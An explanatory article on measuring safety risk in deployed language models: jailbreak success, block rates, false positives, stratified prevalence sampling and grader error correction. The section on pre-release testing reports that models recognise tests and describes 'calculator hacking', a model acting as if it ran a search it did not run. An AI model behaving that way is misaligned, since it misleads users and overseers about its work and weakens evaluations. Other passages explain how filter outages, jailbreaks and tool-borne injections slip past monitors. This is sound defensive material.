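# Monitoring Deployed Language Models for Rising Safety Risk: Jailbreak Success, Blocked Prompts, New Unsafe Outputs and False Positives

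## What is watched in a deployed language model, and why

Safety monitoring of a deployed language model means measuring, from records of real use, whether misuse is rising, whether the model is producing more harmful text, and whether its safeguards are interfering with harmless work. A language model is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others sell access to such models, and each sets a policy on what users may not do with them. Monitoring uses production traffic, which consists of users' real conversations with the model rather than tests. A large service handles millions of these conversations a week, too many for staff to read, so the company relies on counts, automatic labels and small samples, any of which can mislead.

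Monitoring needs to distinguish what people ask for from what they get. A violating request asks for something the provider's policy forbids, whether or not the model answers it. A harmful output is a response that breaks the policy and reaches the user. If violating requests double while harmful outputs stay flat, more people are trying and the safeguards are working. A rise in harmful outputs without a rise in violating requests probably means that something in the model or its safeguards has failed.

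Some users try to get round a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model produce output its rules forbid. A universal jailbreak works with many different forbidden requests, so a user doesn't need a new one for each question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper on jailbreak defences, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on most of the target questions in one subject area, which in the paper is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

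### One request, from prompt to account

In many systems, a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or outputs for policy violations, checks the prompt before the main model answers. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one such system, used with the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Its filters grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and optional yes-or-no detectors check for jailbreak attempts. A flag is a classifier's mark that a conversation may violate policy, and it does not necessarily stop the prompt or output. A block occurs when a safeguard outside the model stops a prompt or output. When Microsoft's filters block a prompt, the developer receives an error with status code 400. Microsoft does not store prompts for filtering, so a developer who wants to study later what the filter caught should log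 the text as well as the error code.

A prompt that gets past the input classifier reaches the model, which may itself decline to help. This is called a refusal. In the logs, a refusal looks like any other finished answer because the request succeeded and the text ended normally. To count refusals or learn whether an answer was harmful, the company needs a grader, a language model or person that labels sampled conversations so that analysts can estimate rates. Published work often fails to distinguish refusals from classifier blocks. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, report a "refusal rate" that actually measures blocks by classifiers.

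An output classifier then scores the response. Microsoft marks an answer that its filter cut off with the finish reason "content_filter". When the service streams an answer, sending it piece by piece as the model generates it, the user may already have seen part of a harmful answer before the filter cuts it off. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered with the ordinary success code, and the only trace is an error message in the filter results. A team that counted only 400s and "content_filter" marks could therefore mistake an outage for a drop in harmful traffic.

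Running an accurate classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic uses a cascade. A linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces while generating text, checks every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier, which scores the reply together with its prompt. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without deciding what users receive. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full cascade flagged 0.05%. A dashboard could label either number "flagged", although the first is over a hundred times the second.

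Comparisons between systems need the same care. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the previous generation of the defence, reported an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with that figure. However, their own version of the older design had a rate of 0.073% on production traffic, and the improvement over that is modest.

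A classifier can trigger interventions other than blocking. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes "response steering," in which the system adds instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware. The system prompt is the standing text that sets how the model should behave, so the model then answers differently. The conversation contains no block and perhaps no refusal, so it will look like normal traffic unless the log records the intervention.

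Slower checks run offline afterwards. When Microsoft's algorithms detect signs of recurring abuse, the company may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. Language models review the sample by default, and staff review it when necessary. Staff can open only material that the system has already flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, and some customers have approval to opt out of storage and human review. These rules protect privacy, but they also mean that the human labels come from traffic already considered suspicious and provide little evidence of what the classifiers missed.

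In its offline work, Anthropic uses software to group conversations with similar meanings into clusters, and also summarizes individual interactions. Analysts can then spot an account that looks harmful only in aggregate, such as one running an automated influence operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the company's investigations as a safety net for harms that standard detection missed.

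Action against the account comes last and produces its own records of warnings, access limits and bans. At Microsoft, repeated jailbreak attempts make a high abuse score more likely because they suggest intent. Microsoft also gives customers a count of potentially abusive users over time, but only if their requests include the user information it needs to build the count.

Applications that use tools have more places to watch. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical one into eight stages. Software around the model looks up available tools, runs the ones the model selects and feeds the results back before the final answer. Hostile instructions can enter through the user's prompt, a retrieved document or a tool's output, and a log of only prompts and answers would miss the last two.

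### The four signals

From these records a monitoring team can build four signals of changing risk.

- The jailbreak success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that end in harmful output, and a rise could mean that a new technique is spreading or that an update has weakened a safeguard.
- Groups of prompts that safeguards block again and again could, when they grow, point to an organised campaign, to a few persistent users, or to a harmless activity that a filter has begun to catch.
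- New clusters of unsafe output could mean a kind of misuse nobody had listed, or a fault that arrived with a new model.
- Concentrations of false positives, meaning harmless traffic that a safeguard flags or blocks, could mean that a classifier has gone wrong for one subject, language or profession.

False positives are easy to neglect because the safeguards themselves cause the harm. Cunningham and colleagues found a mild case during development, when their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemistry teacher would notice this every day, even though it would barely change an average over all traffic.

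No signal can safely be interpreted alone. For example, the number of blocked prompts, the most readily available figure, can rise because attacks increased or because someone made the classifier stricter.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Providers test language models before release, but these tests don't settle whether a model will be safe in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that used about 1.3 million production conversations for comparison, gives three reasons. Test suites cover only the uses that somebody foresaw. Test writers often choose prompts because they are difficult or hostile, so the failure rate on a suite is not an estimate of the failure rate in use. Models can also recognise tests. When the researchers asked a model to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled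 98.9–100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, although it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently when tested.

The same researchers got better forecasts by taking real conversations with an older model, cutting each off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. They used the share of harmful replies as the forecast. For categories of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, they compared this method with OpenAI's conventional test of difficult prompts. The comparison was small because the conventional test covers only disallowed content. The new method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, while the conventional test did so in 54%, which is close to chance.

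Even so, the improved method badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect simulated environment the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering may therefore fix much of the problem.

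Engineering will not solve the problem that tests can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a test of 1 million conversations, but it would occur about once a week in a service that handles 10 million a week.

Drift is a change over time in traffic, attacks or model behaviour that makes old measurements or detectors less accurate. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons among its causes. For a typical category, they found that the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though they caution that changes to system prompts make this result harder to interpret. Replayed conversations also contain only the attacks that people had thought of when the conversations took place.

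Attackers adapt to defences. Anthropic paid outside testers to break an intermediate version of its cascade, and in 569,000 queries none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all the target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside that programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and much effort. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that operators should treat security failures as a normal part of operation, and watch for and respond to them. Their position paper reports no measurements, but Anthropic's experience fits their conclusion well.

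Tests are still important after release for detecting changes in the system's behaviour. The company runs the same prompts, called a fixed test set, at regular intervals. Because these prompts do not change, the results cannot show what users have started to ask.

### Why an accurate classifier is wrong half the time

Because most conversations are harmless, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can flag more harmless conversations than violating ones. Take a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a week, of which 10,000 contain a violating request. The prevalence of violating requests, their share of all conversations, is 0.1%. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of violating conversations (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). Each week it would flag about 9,000 violating conversations and 9,990 harmless ones.

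The classifier flags 9,000 of the 10,000 violating conversations and misses the other 1,000, which are false negatives. It also flags 9,990 of the 9,990,000 harmless conversations (0.1%), for a total of 18,990 flags. Precision, the share of flagged items that violate policy, is 9,000 / 18,990, or 47%. A company that banned accounts based on a single flag would therefore act on more harmless conversations than violating ones.

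With π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general rule is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

and prevalence does much of the work in it. The table keeps the same classifier and the same 10 million conversations and changes only the number of violating requests.

| Violating conversations per week | Violating conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
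|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

So a precision that a team measured on a test set where half the examples are harmful does not carry over to production. Better recall improves precision only slightly. In the middle row, a classifier that caught every violating conversation would reach only 50% precision, whereas halving the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise it to 64%. At two minutes each, checking the 18,990 flags by hand would take 633 hours, or a working week for about sixteen people.

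The assumed error rate is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for several of their experiments so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. These shares include correct flags, so the false positive rate should be no higher than roughly these figures. However, their classifiers cover only weapons capable of mass harm. Violating requests are probably much rarer than one in a thousand in such a narrow field, so the top row of the table may be the better guide. The 90% recall is the least certain number in the example, because a company can learn its true recall only by finding violations that the classifier missed.

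### The state of practice

Practitioners have no settled method for any of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what they lack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, made partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 people at a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. The team expanded its reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme.

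The result is a list of problems that informed people raised. Because it is not a survey, it cannot show how many companies have a given problem. The reading stopped at June 2025, and the quotations from attendees come from notes. Attendance at the three workshops adds up to 216 people, but an appendix gives a total of over 250.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service is consistent), human factors (whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality), security (whether it can withstand attack and misuse), compliance (whether it follows laws and rules) and large-scale impacts (whether it promotes human flourishing). Monitoring for misuse falls mainly under security and compliance, but it shares its hardest measurement problems with functionality, where attendees asked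 for thresholds that would trigger a review and for baselines, without which nobody can tell whether a week's figure is high.

Several of the other gaps directly affect the hypothetical service above. Trustworthy labelled data is scarce, and without it nobody can know either the 90% recall or the 47% precision. Logs are scattered across distributed systems, so matching a block to the later review and the action on the account takes substantial work. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of 9 March 2026, lists this fragmentation and the difficulty of detecting drift among the barriers it highlights. Attendees also complained that they lacked standards to monitor against and a clear plan for responding to anomalies.

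The finding most relevant here is that organisations do little to track violations of their terms of service. The evidence for it is thin, consisting of an attendee's remark that many organisations do not monitor for abuses such as the generation of child sexual abuse material with adapted models, and a paper on how little developers publish about enforcement. Microsoft and Anthropic do monitor, by their own accounts, so the finding may fit smaller deployers better than the large providers. The only listed barrier specific to security is detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system itself. There is no entry for measuring jailbreak success.

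## Counting events and estimating the basic rates

Every rate in safety monitoring is one count divided by another, and both counts come from the log. A team can rarely fill a gap in the log later. For example, if nobody recorded which classifier version scored conversations in early March, the team can't tell in June whether March's jump in blocks came from a change in user behavior or a classifier update.

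### What each record needs

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, advise operators to log more than prompts and completions. Their list adds the model version, policy decisions, the outputs of safety detectors, the arguments that the model sends to tools, the identifiers of retrieved documents and users' approvals. To calculate rates and compare them from week to week, a team needs roughly these fields:

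| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time | Weekly rates, and matching a jump to a release or an event |
| Model, classifier and policy versions | Telling a change in users from a change in the system |
| Classifier scores | Recalculating old flags at a new threshold |
| Decision, including filter failures | Counting flags and blocks, and telling a quiet week from an outage |
| Harm category | Separate rates for each kind of harm |
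| Language and product | Finding which users a change affects |
| Conversation identifier and turn number | Counting messages or conversations |
| Pseudonymous account | Counting people, and spotting a few heavy users |
| Sampling probability, if a grader labelled it | Weighting the labelled sample correctly |

Scores are worth storing alongside blocking decisions because they let analysts compare periods with different thresholds. Suppose a company lowers its blocking threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 on a Tuesday. An analyst can use the stored scores to count how many of Monday's conversations would have crossed 0.8, which the decisions alone don't show, and compare the two days at the same threshold.

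A pseudonymous account is a stable code that replaces a name. Microsoft asks customers to send such a code, a GUID, with each request and to keep sensitive personal information out of that field. The log is itself a hazard, since Natanzi and Tang list logs that contain secrets as one way a deployment can fail, and insiders with access to logs as possible attackers. One compromise is to delete the text after a set period and keep the versions, scores and labels, but then nobody can relabel old conversations when the policy changes.

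### Traffic missing from the count

Even a complete log may cover only part of the service. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, report what Anthropic's clustering software found in one million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. They used only the free and Pro tiers, leaving out Team and Enterprise customers, zero-retention customers, and everyone who reaches the model through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use. These exclusions apply to the published results, and Anthropic's internal enforcement may cover more. To protect privacy, the software also discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, so a single prolific account can't form a visible cluster.

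Williams and colleagues excluded more kinds of conversation from their study of ChatGPT traffic. They used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They dropped Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and all traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding product Codex. They also dropped conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They acknowledge that their rates best represent the conversations that remained.

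The missing traffic is unlikely to resemble the rest. Someone planning misuse has a reason to choose a temporary chat, and will probably use the API if they want to automate it. Attached files can also contain hostile instructions.

The hypothetical service from the previous section has 10 million conversations a week, of which 0.1% contain a violating request. Suppose it has another 4 million conversations that the team cannot sample. The true prevalence across the service is 0.16% if 0.3% of those are violating, but 0.09% if only 0.05% are. The team cannot find out which is right by sampling more of the 10 million conversations it can see.

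Movement of conversations between the two parts is worse, because it looks like a trend. If 3,000 violating conversations a week shift from ordinary chats to temporary ones, measured prevalence falls by 30% even though nothing has improved. A team should report coverage (the share of all conversations eligible for sampling) beside every rate. Where contracts forbid storing text, the team may still be able to keep classifier scores and decisions, which would at least reveal a large shift.

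### Messages, conversations and accounts

A team can get very different percentages from the same week of data depending on what it counts. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns with equal probability and reported misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, so a 40-turn conversation had 40 times the weight of a one-turn conversation. Tamkin and colleagues counted conversations. For its mental health figures, discussed below, OpenAI counted both users and messages.

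Suppose the hypothetical service has 2 million active accounts. Its 10,000 violating conversations could come from 8,000 people who each make a violating request once or twice, or from 50 accounts running scripts that open 200 violating conversations each. The rate per conversation is 0.1% in both cases, but the rate per account is 0.4% in the first and 0.0025% in the second. The first case calls for better safeguards or a clearer policy, while the company can deal with the second in an afternoon by banning the 50 accounts.

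Account rates can mislead when tracked over time because they rise with usage, even if the share of violating messages stays the same. If each message has a small chance *a* of containing a violating request, a user who sends *m* messages has a chance of 1 − (1 − *a*)^*m* of making at least one. With *a* at 0.01%, that chance is 0.2% for 20 messages and 0.4% for 40. So if people use the product twice as much, the share of accounts with a violation roughly doubles. Lengthening the window from a week to a month has a similar effect.

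Message counts, by contrast, are inflated by retries. A person who sends ten versions of a prompt in one conversation, all of them blocked, adds ten to the count of blocked messages but only one each to the counts of affected conversations and accounts. A stricter filter can lead to more retries, which raise the rate of blocked messages beyond the filter's direct effect. Conversation counts depend on product design. If the company redesigns its app so that each user has one endless thread, the number of conversations falls sharply and every rate per conversation jumps.

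The unit to count should depend on the harm being measured. Meta counts views when it measures violating posts, because it assumes that harm grows with the number of times people see them. For fake accounts it counts accounts, whether or not anyone looks at them. A company running a language model could count outputs to estimate how much harmful text reached users, and accounts to estimate how many people are trying to get it. It could count whole conversations for harms that build up over several turns. The company also needs data that allow the count it chooses. Software removed account-linked identifiers from OpenAI's data before Williams and colleagues used it in their evaluations, which is good for privacy but makes it hard to count people.

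### The block rate

Commercial dashboards display the block rate prominently. As of July 2025, Microsoft's dashboard for its hosted OpenAI models showed the number of blocked requests and the block rate over time, and split both into four categories: hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. These views did not show jailbreak attempts separately. Other charts showed the severity of flagged content. A separate pane listed potentially abusive users, each with an abuse score from 0 to 1, the recent trend in that score and the share of the user's requests that counted as abusive. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI monitoring data reference* also lists two counts that customers can track, Blocked Volume and Harmful Volume Detected.

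Microsoft presents the block-rate view as a way to understand trends in harmful requests, which works only if the classifier and the harmless traffic stay the same. If every flag leads to a block, the hypothetical service has a block rate of 0.19%, with the same 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate. The table shows how four changes affect that block rate.

| What changed | Conversations blocked | Block rate | Precision of blocks | Violating conversations missed |
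|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18,990 | 0.19% | 47% | 1,000 |
| Violating requests double | 27,980 | 0.28% | 64% | 2,000 |
| False positive rate doubles | 28,980 | 0.29% | 31% | 1,000 |
| 5 million more harmless conversations | 23,990 | 0.16% | 38% | 1,000 |
| Violating requests double and recall halves | 18,980 | 0.19% | 47% | 11,000 |

The second and third rows look almost the same on a chart, but in one misuse has doubled, and in the other the filter has started turning away twice as many harmless users. If the filter is turning away more harmless users, tightening it would make the problem worse.

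Labelling a random sample of blocked conversations shows whether violating requests or the false positive rate has doubled. In a sample of 100, about 64 will be truly violating if violating requests have doubled, but only about 31 if the false positive rate has. The margin of error on each figure is about nine percentage points, so 100 labels are enough to tell the two cases apart. At two minutes each, the labelling takes a little over three hours. Multiplying precision, the share of blocks that are truly violating, by the number of blocks gives the number of violating conversations that the classifier caught. This is 18,000 in the first case and 9,000 in the second.

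In the fourth row, harmless use has grown by half. The number of blocks rises by 26% but the block rate falls, so a manager looking at the count and another looking at the rate could reach opposite conclusions about the same week.

The last row shows the dangerous case, in which a new jailbreak has spread. As a result, twice as many people make violating requests, and the classifier catches only half the share of those requests that it used to. The number of blocks, the block rate and the precision barely change, yet the classifier misses 11,000 violating conversations instead of 1,000. The model may still refuse many of those requests. But the team can't detect the change from blocked traffic, however carefully it labels the blocks, so it has to look at traffic that the classifier let through.

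The severity charts can help distinguish a change in filter settings from a change in user behavior, because they include everything the filters flagged, whether or not it was blocked. If someone lowers the blocking threshold from high severity to medium, the block rate jumps but the severity distribution stays the same, which suggests that user behavior hasn't changed.

### How Meta and YouTube define prevalence

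Social media companies faced this problem years earlier. The share of removed hate speech that Facebook's own systems found before anyone complained rose from 23.6% to over 97% (Facebook, 2021). This share doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up, because the denominator contains only content that the company removed. If software found 97 posts and users reported 3, the figure is 97% whether ten violating posts stayed up or ten million did. The company therefore treats prevalence as its most important metric.

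Meta defines prevalence as the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated number of all views. Staff label a sample of views by hand. If prevalence is 0.18% to 0.20%, 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. The range is a 95% interval that reflects sampling error. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and excludes private messages.

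YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* explains why the company counts views by comparing a video that stays up for more than a day and gets 100 views with content that reaches thousands of people in its first few hours. A measure of removal speed would favour the second, although it probably did more harm. Google's *Transparency Report* adds that the rate excludes spam and will rise whenever the company prohibits a new type of content. Such a rise would come from the policy change, which is one reason to record the policy version in every log entry.

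A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so counting replies is close to counting views. The nearest counterpart to these platform metrics is therefore the prevalence of harmful replies, which a company estimates by labelling replies. To estimate the prevalence of violating requests, it must label the requests too. Like the platform metrics, an overall rate gives every case equal weight, so a mild insult counts as much as working instructions for a weapon. The team should therefore keep separate rates for severe categories.

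### Random samples and stratified samples

The simplest way to estimate prevalence is to have a grader label a random sample of conversations and calculate the share marked as violating. This estimate is unbiased, but it is very noisy when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains ten violating ones on average, and about 95% of such samples contain between 4 and 16. The team's estimate could therefore range from 0.04% to 0.16% with no change in the traffic. To get within 10% of the true value with 95% confidence, the team would need about 384,000 conversations, or 12,800 hours of human reading at two minutes each.

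Stratified sampling gets more from the same effort. The team divides traffic into groups, called strata, by how risky a classifier thinks each item is, and samples the risky strata more heavily. It then weights each stratum's result by that stratum's share of all traffic:

estimated prevalence = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ

where W is a stratum's share of traffic and p is the violating share in the sample from that stratum. The weights undo the deliberate oversampling. The classifier's scores need not be accurate for the estimate to be unbiased. Bad scores only make it noisier.

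Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, reviewed a working example in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). Google commissioned and paid for the review. Barnett had no access to the underlying data or code and did not assess the quality of the human labels, but the method is standard and anyone can check his calculations. YouTube sorts videos by classifier score into four strata and puts videos without a score, such as very recent uploads, into a fifth. Barnett built a hypothetical population that resembles YouTube's and divided a day's sample of 4,000 views among these strata as YouTube would. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

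| Stratum | Share of all views | Violating share | Views sampled | Violating views expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

The true rate in this population is 0.20%. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.054 percentage points with the stratified sample and 0.071 points with a simple random sample of 4,000 views. A simple random sample would have to include about 6,800 views to match the stratified one. Barnett also tried splitting each of the four scored strata in two, but this reduced the standard deviation only to 0.052 points, so adding more strata has little benefit.

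Most of the remaining noise comes from the stratum that looks safest. It holds 80% of views, and its sample contains about one violating view a day. Each such view adds 0.04 percentage points to the estimate, a fifth of the total. Daily figures therefore jump about a good deal. YouTube's published figures are quarterly averages of about 91 daily estimates, which brings the margin of error down to roughly 0.01 points. From the start of 2020 to the start of 2021 they stayed between 0.17% and 0.20%. (Barnett's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01%, which contradicts his own table and looks like a confusion with the margin of error.)

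YouTube adjusts its sample sizes every day, using each stratum's violation rate over the previous 90 days. If violations start to appear among videos with low scores, it samples more of those videos. Barnett suggested comparing the 90-day averages with shorter ones, such as 30-day averages, because a long average is slow to reflect a sudden change. For language models, the shorter window seems safer because a jailbreak can spread in days. The stratum for items without a score is also worth copying, because conversations that went through while a filter was down belong there and may be riskier than average.

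In the hypothetical service, two strata are enough to show the gain: the 18,990 flagged conversations and the 9,981,010 unflagged ones. Suppose graders label 1,000 flagged conversations and find 474 violating, then label 9,000 unflagged ones and find one violating. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents about 19 in the traffic, and each unflagged one represents about 1,109. The estimate is 474 × 19 + 1 × 1,109, or about 10,100 violating conversations, which is 0.101% of the traffic. Its standard deviation is about 0.011 percentage points. A simple random sample would need around 83,000 conversations for the same precision.

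An analyst who forgot the weights would divide 475 by 10,000 and report a prevalence of 4.75%, nearly fifty times too high. The record of each labelled conversation should include its sampling probability, because somebody who finds the table months later may not know how the team chose the conversations and could easily make this mistake.

The same sample gives only a weak estimate of recall. With one violating conversation in the unflagged sample, estimated recall is 89%; it would be 80% with two and 100% with none. All three results are quite likely when true recall is 90%. To estimate recall with any confidence, a team has to pool many weeks of unflagged samples, or split the unflagged traffic further by score and sample more heavily from conversations that came close to being flagged.

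### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the grader's labels are correct. Human graders make mistakes, and Meta sometimes has two reviewers label the same item, with a third to break ties. Language models also make mistakes, but they make it affordable to grade far larger samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company has begun using AI tools in measuring prevalence and that its next reports will reflect this.

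If the team knows how often the grader errs, it can correct for the errors with a formula from medical screening, the Rogan–Gladen correction. It needs the grader's recall and its specificity, which is the share of harmless conversations that the grader correctly leaves unmarked (one minus the false positive rate). The marked share q has two parts, the violating conversations that the grader catches and the harmless ones that it marks by mistake:

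q = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the prevalence π gives

π = (q + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The classifier in the hypothetical service can serve as the grader. It has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, and it marks 0.19% of conversations. The formula gives a true prevalence of (0.0019 − 0.001) / 0.899, or 0.10%.

Now suppose the real specificity is 99.85%. The same marked share then implies a prevalence of only 0.044%, so a difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity cuts the estimate by more than half. At 99.8% the formula returns a negative number, so the team at least knows that an input must be wrong. Recall matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

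The correction is only as good as the team's estimate of specificity, which takes many conversations to measure precisely. In a test on 10,000 harmless conversations, a specificity of 99.9% produces about 10 false marks and one of 99.85% produces about 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To estimate specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, the team would need about 100,000 conversations that it knows to be harmless.

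Specificity also changes with the traffic. If exams bring a wave of chemistry homework and the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, the marked share rises to 0.24%. A team that corrects this share with the old specificity will report a prevalence of 0.16%, an increase of more than half, even though the true prevalence hasn't changed. It is therefore usually better to stratify by the grader's mark. Each week, people check a random sample of the marked conversations and another of the unmarked ones, and the team weights the two results as before. This method uses the current week's error rates instead of those from an old test.

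The share of turns a grader marks is an upper limit on the share it marks falsely, because false marks are included in the total. Williams and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, to label replies in 20 categories, and described their rates as outputs of a validated but imperfect procedure. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless turn in 10,000 would have produced about 10 false cases per 100,000, far more than their forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking. The grader's specificity in that sample must therefore have been well above 99.99%. This doesn't show that the 1.7 were real cases, or how many real cases the grader missed.

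### When a sample contains no cases

A sample will often contain no cases of the rarest harms. The estimated rate is then zero, though the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is π, the chance of finding no cases in n random conversations is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for π gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

Finding no cases in 30,000 conversations thus gives an upper bound of 0.01% on the rate. In a service with 10 million conversations a week, a rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 cases a week. To show that a harm occurs less than once in 10 million conversations, the team would have to check 30 million conversations and find no cases.

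The rule assumes a random sample and a grader that recognises every case in it. If the grader's recall is 70%, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.7n), or 0.014% in the example. Finding one case raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to about 6.3/n, so a single case in a category that previously had none is weak evidence that the rate has risen.

When Meta's reviewers find too few violations to estimate a rate precisely, the company publishes only an upper limit. Its example is a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda, meaning no more than 4 views in every 10,000. Meta cautions that such a limit can shift by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change. A rise from 0.04% to 0.06% therefore doesn't show that terrorist propaganda rose by half, because the limit depends on the sample reviewed.

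The bound also shows that finding no violations in a sample of unflagged traffic is weak evidence of high recall. Suppose the graders in the stratified example had found no violations in their 9,000 unflagged conversations. The upper bound would be 0.033%, or about 3,300 missed violating conversations a week. Recall could then be as low as 73%, although the point estimate would be 100%.

Zeros also cause problems in ratios, because dividing this week's rate by last week's is impossible if last week's was zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a case to the count and one to the sample size. For no cases in 30,000, this gives 0.0017%. This figure is convenient for comparing rates, but it is a sixth of the upper bound, so a report shouldn't present it as the highest plausible rate. They also decided in advance that a new kind of misbehaviour should count as detectable at a rate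 of about 0.003%. By the rule of three, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case at that rate.

### OpenAI's figures on mental-health emergencies

Few companies have published prevalence figures for conversations with a language model. The best-known come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). They concern users in distress rather than rule-breakers, but the measurement problem is the same.

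| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns do not always measure the same thing. In the second row, the user figure covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Dividing one by the other therefore does not show how many such messages an affected person sends. The rows also overlap because one user can show several signs, so the total share of users is not the sum of the rows, 0.37%.

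OpenAI calls these figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It explains in a footnote that its detection system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. But it publishes no margins of error and no specificity, and when the reported rates are this low, even a small error rate could account for much of the total. If the system wrongly marked one harmless message in 20,000, false positives would make up half of the 0.01% in the first row. The figures for users are even more sensitive to such errors. Suppose that people send 40 messages a week and that one marked message is enough to count a user. An error rate of one message in 100,000 would then wrongly count about 0.04% of users, more than half of the 0.07%. OpenAI may well have stricter rules for counting a user, and its system may be more accurate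 than this, but outsiders can't check either.

Small percentages still mean many people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than one billion in September 2026. If the October 2025 rates still held, 0.07% would be 700,000 people a week and 0.15% would be 1.5 million.

The same announcement omits the rate of bad responses about self-harm and suicide in real use. OpenAI reports that the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations on these topics, but it chose those conversations for their difficulty, so they do not represent real traffic. For real traffic, it gives only a relative change, an estimated 65% reduction in responses that fall short of the guidelines. A 65% cut could take the failure rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Without the actual failure rate, nobody outside the company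 can work out how many people in distress received a poor answer, which corresponds to the prevalence of harmful output.

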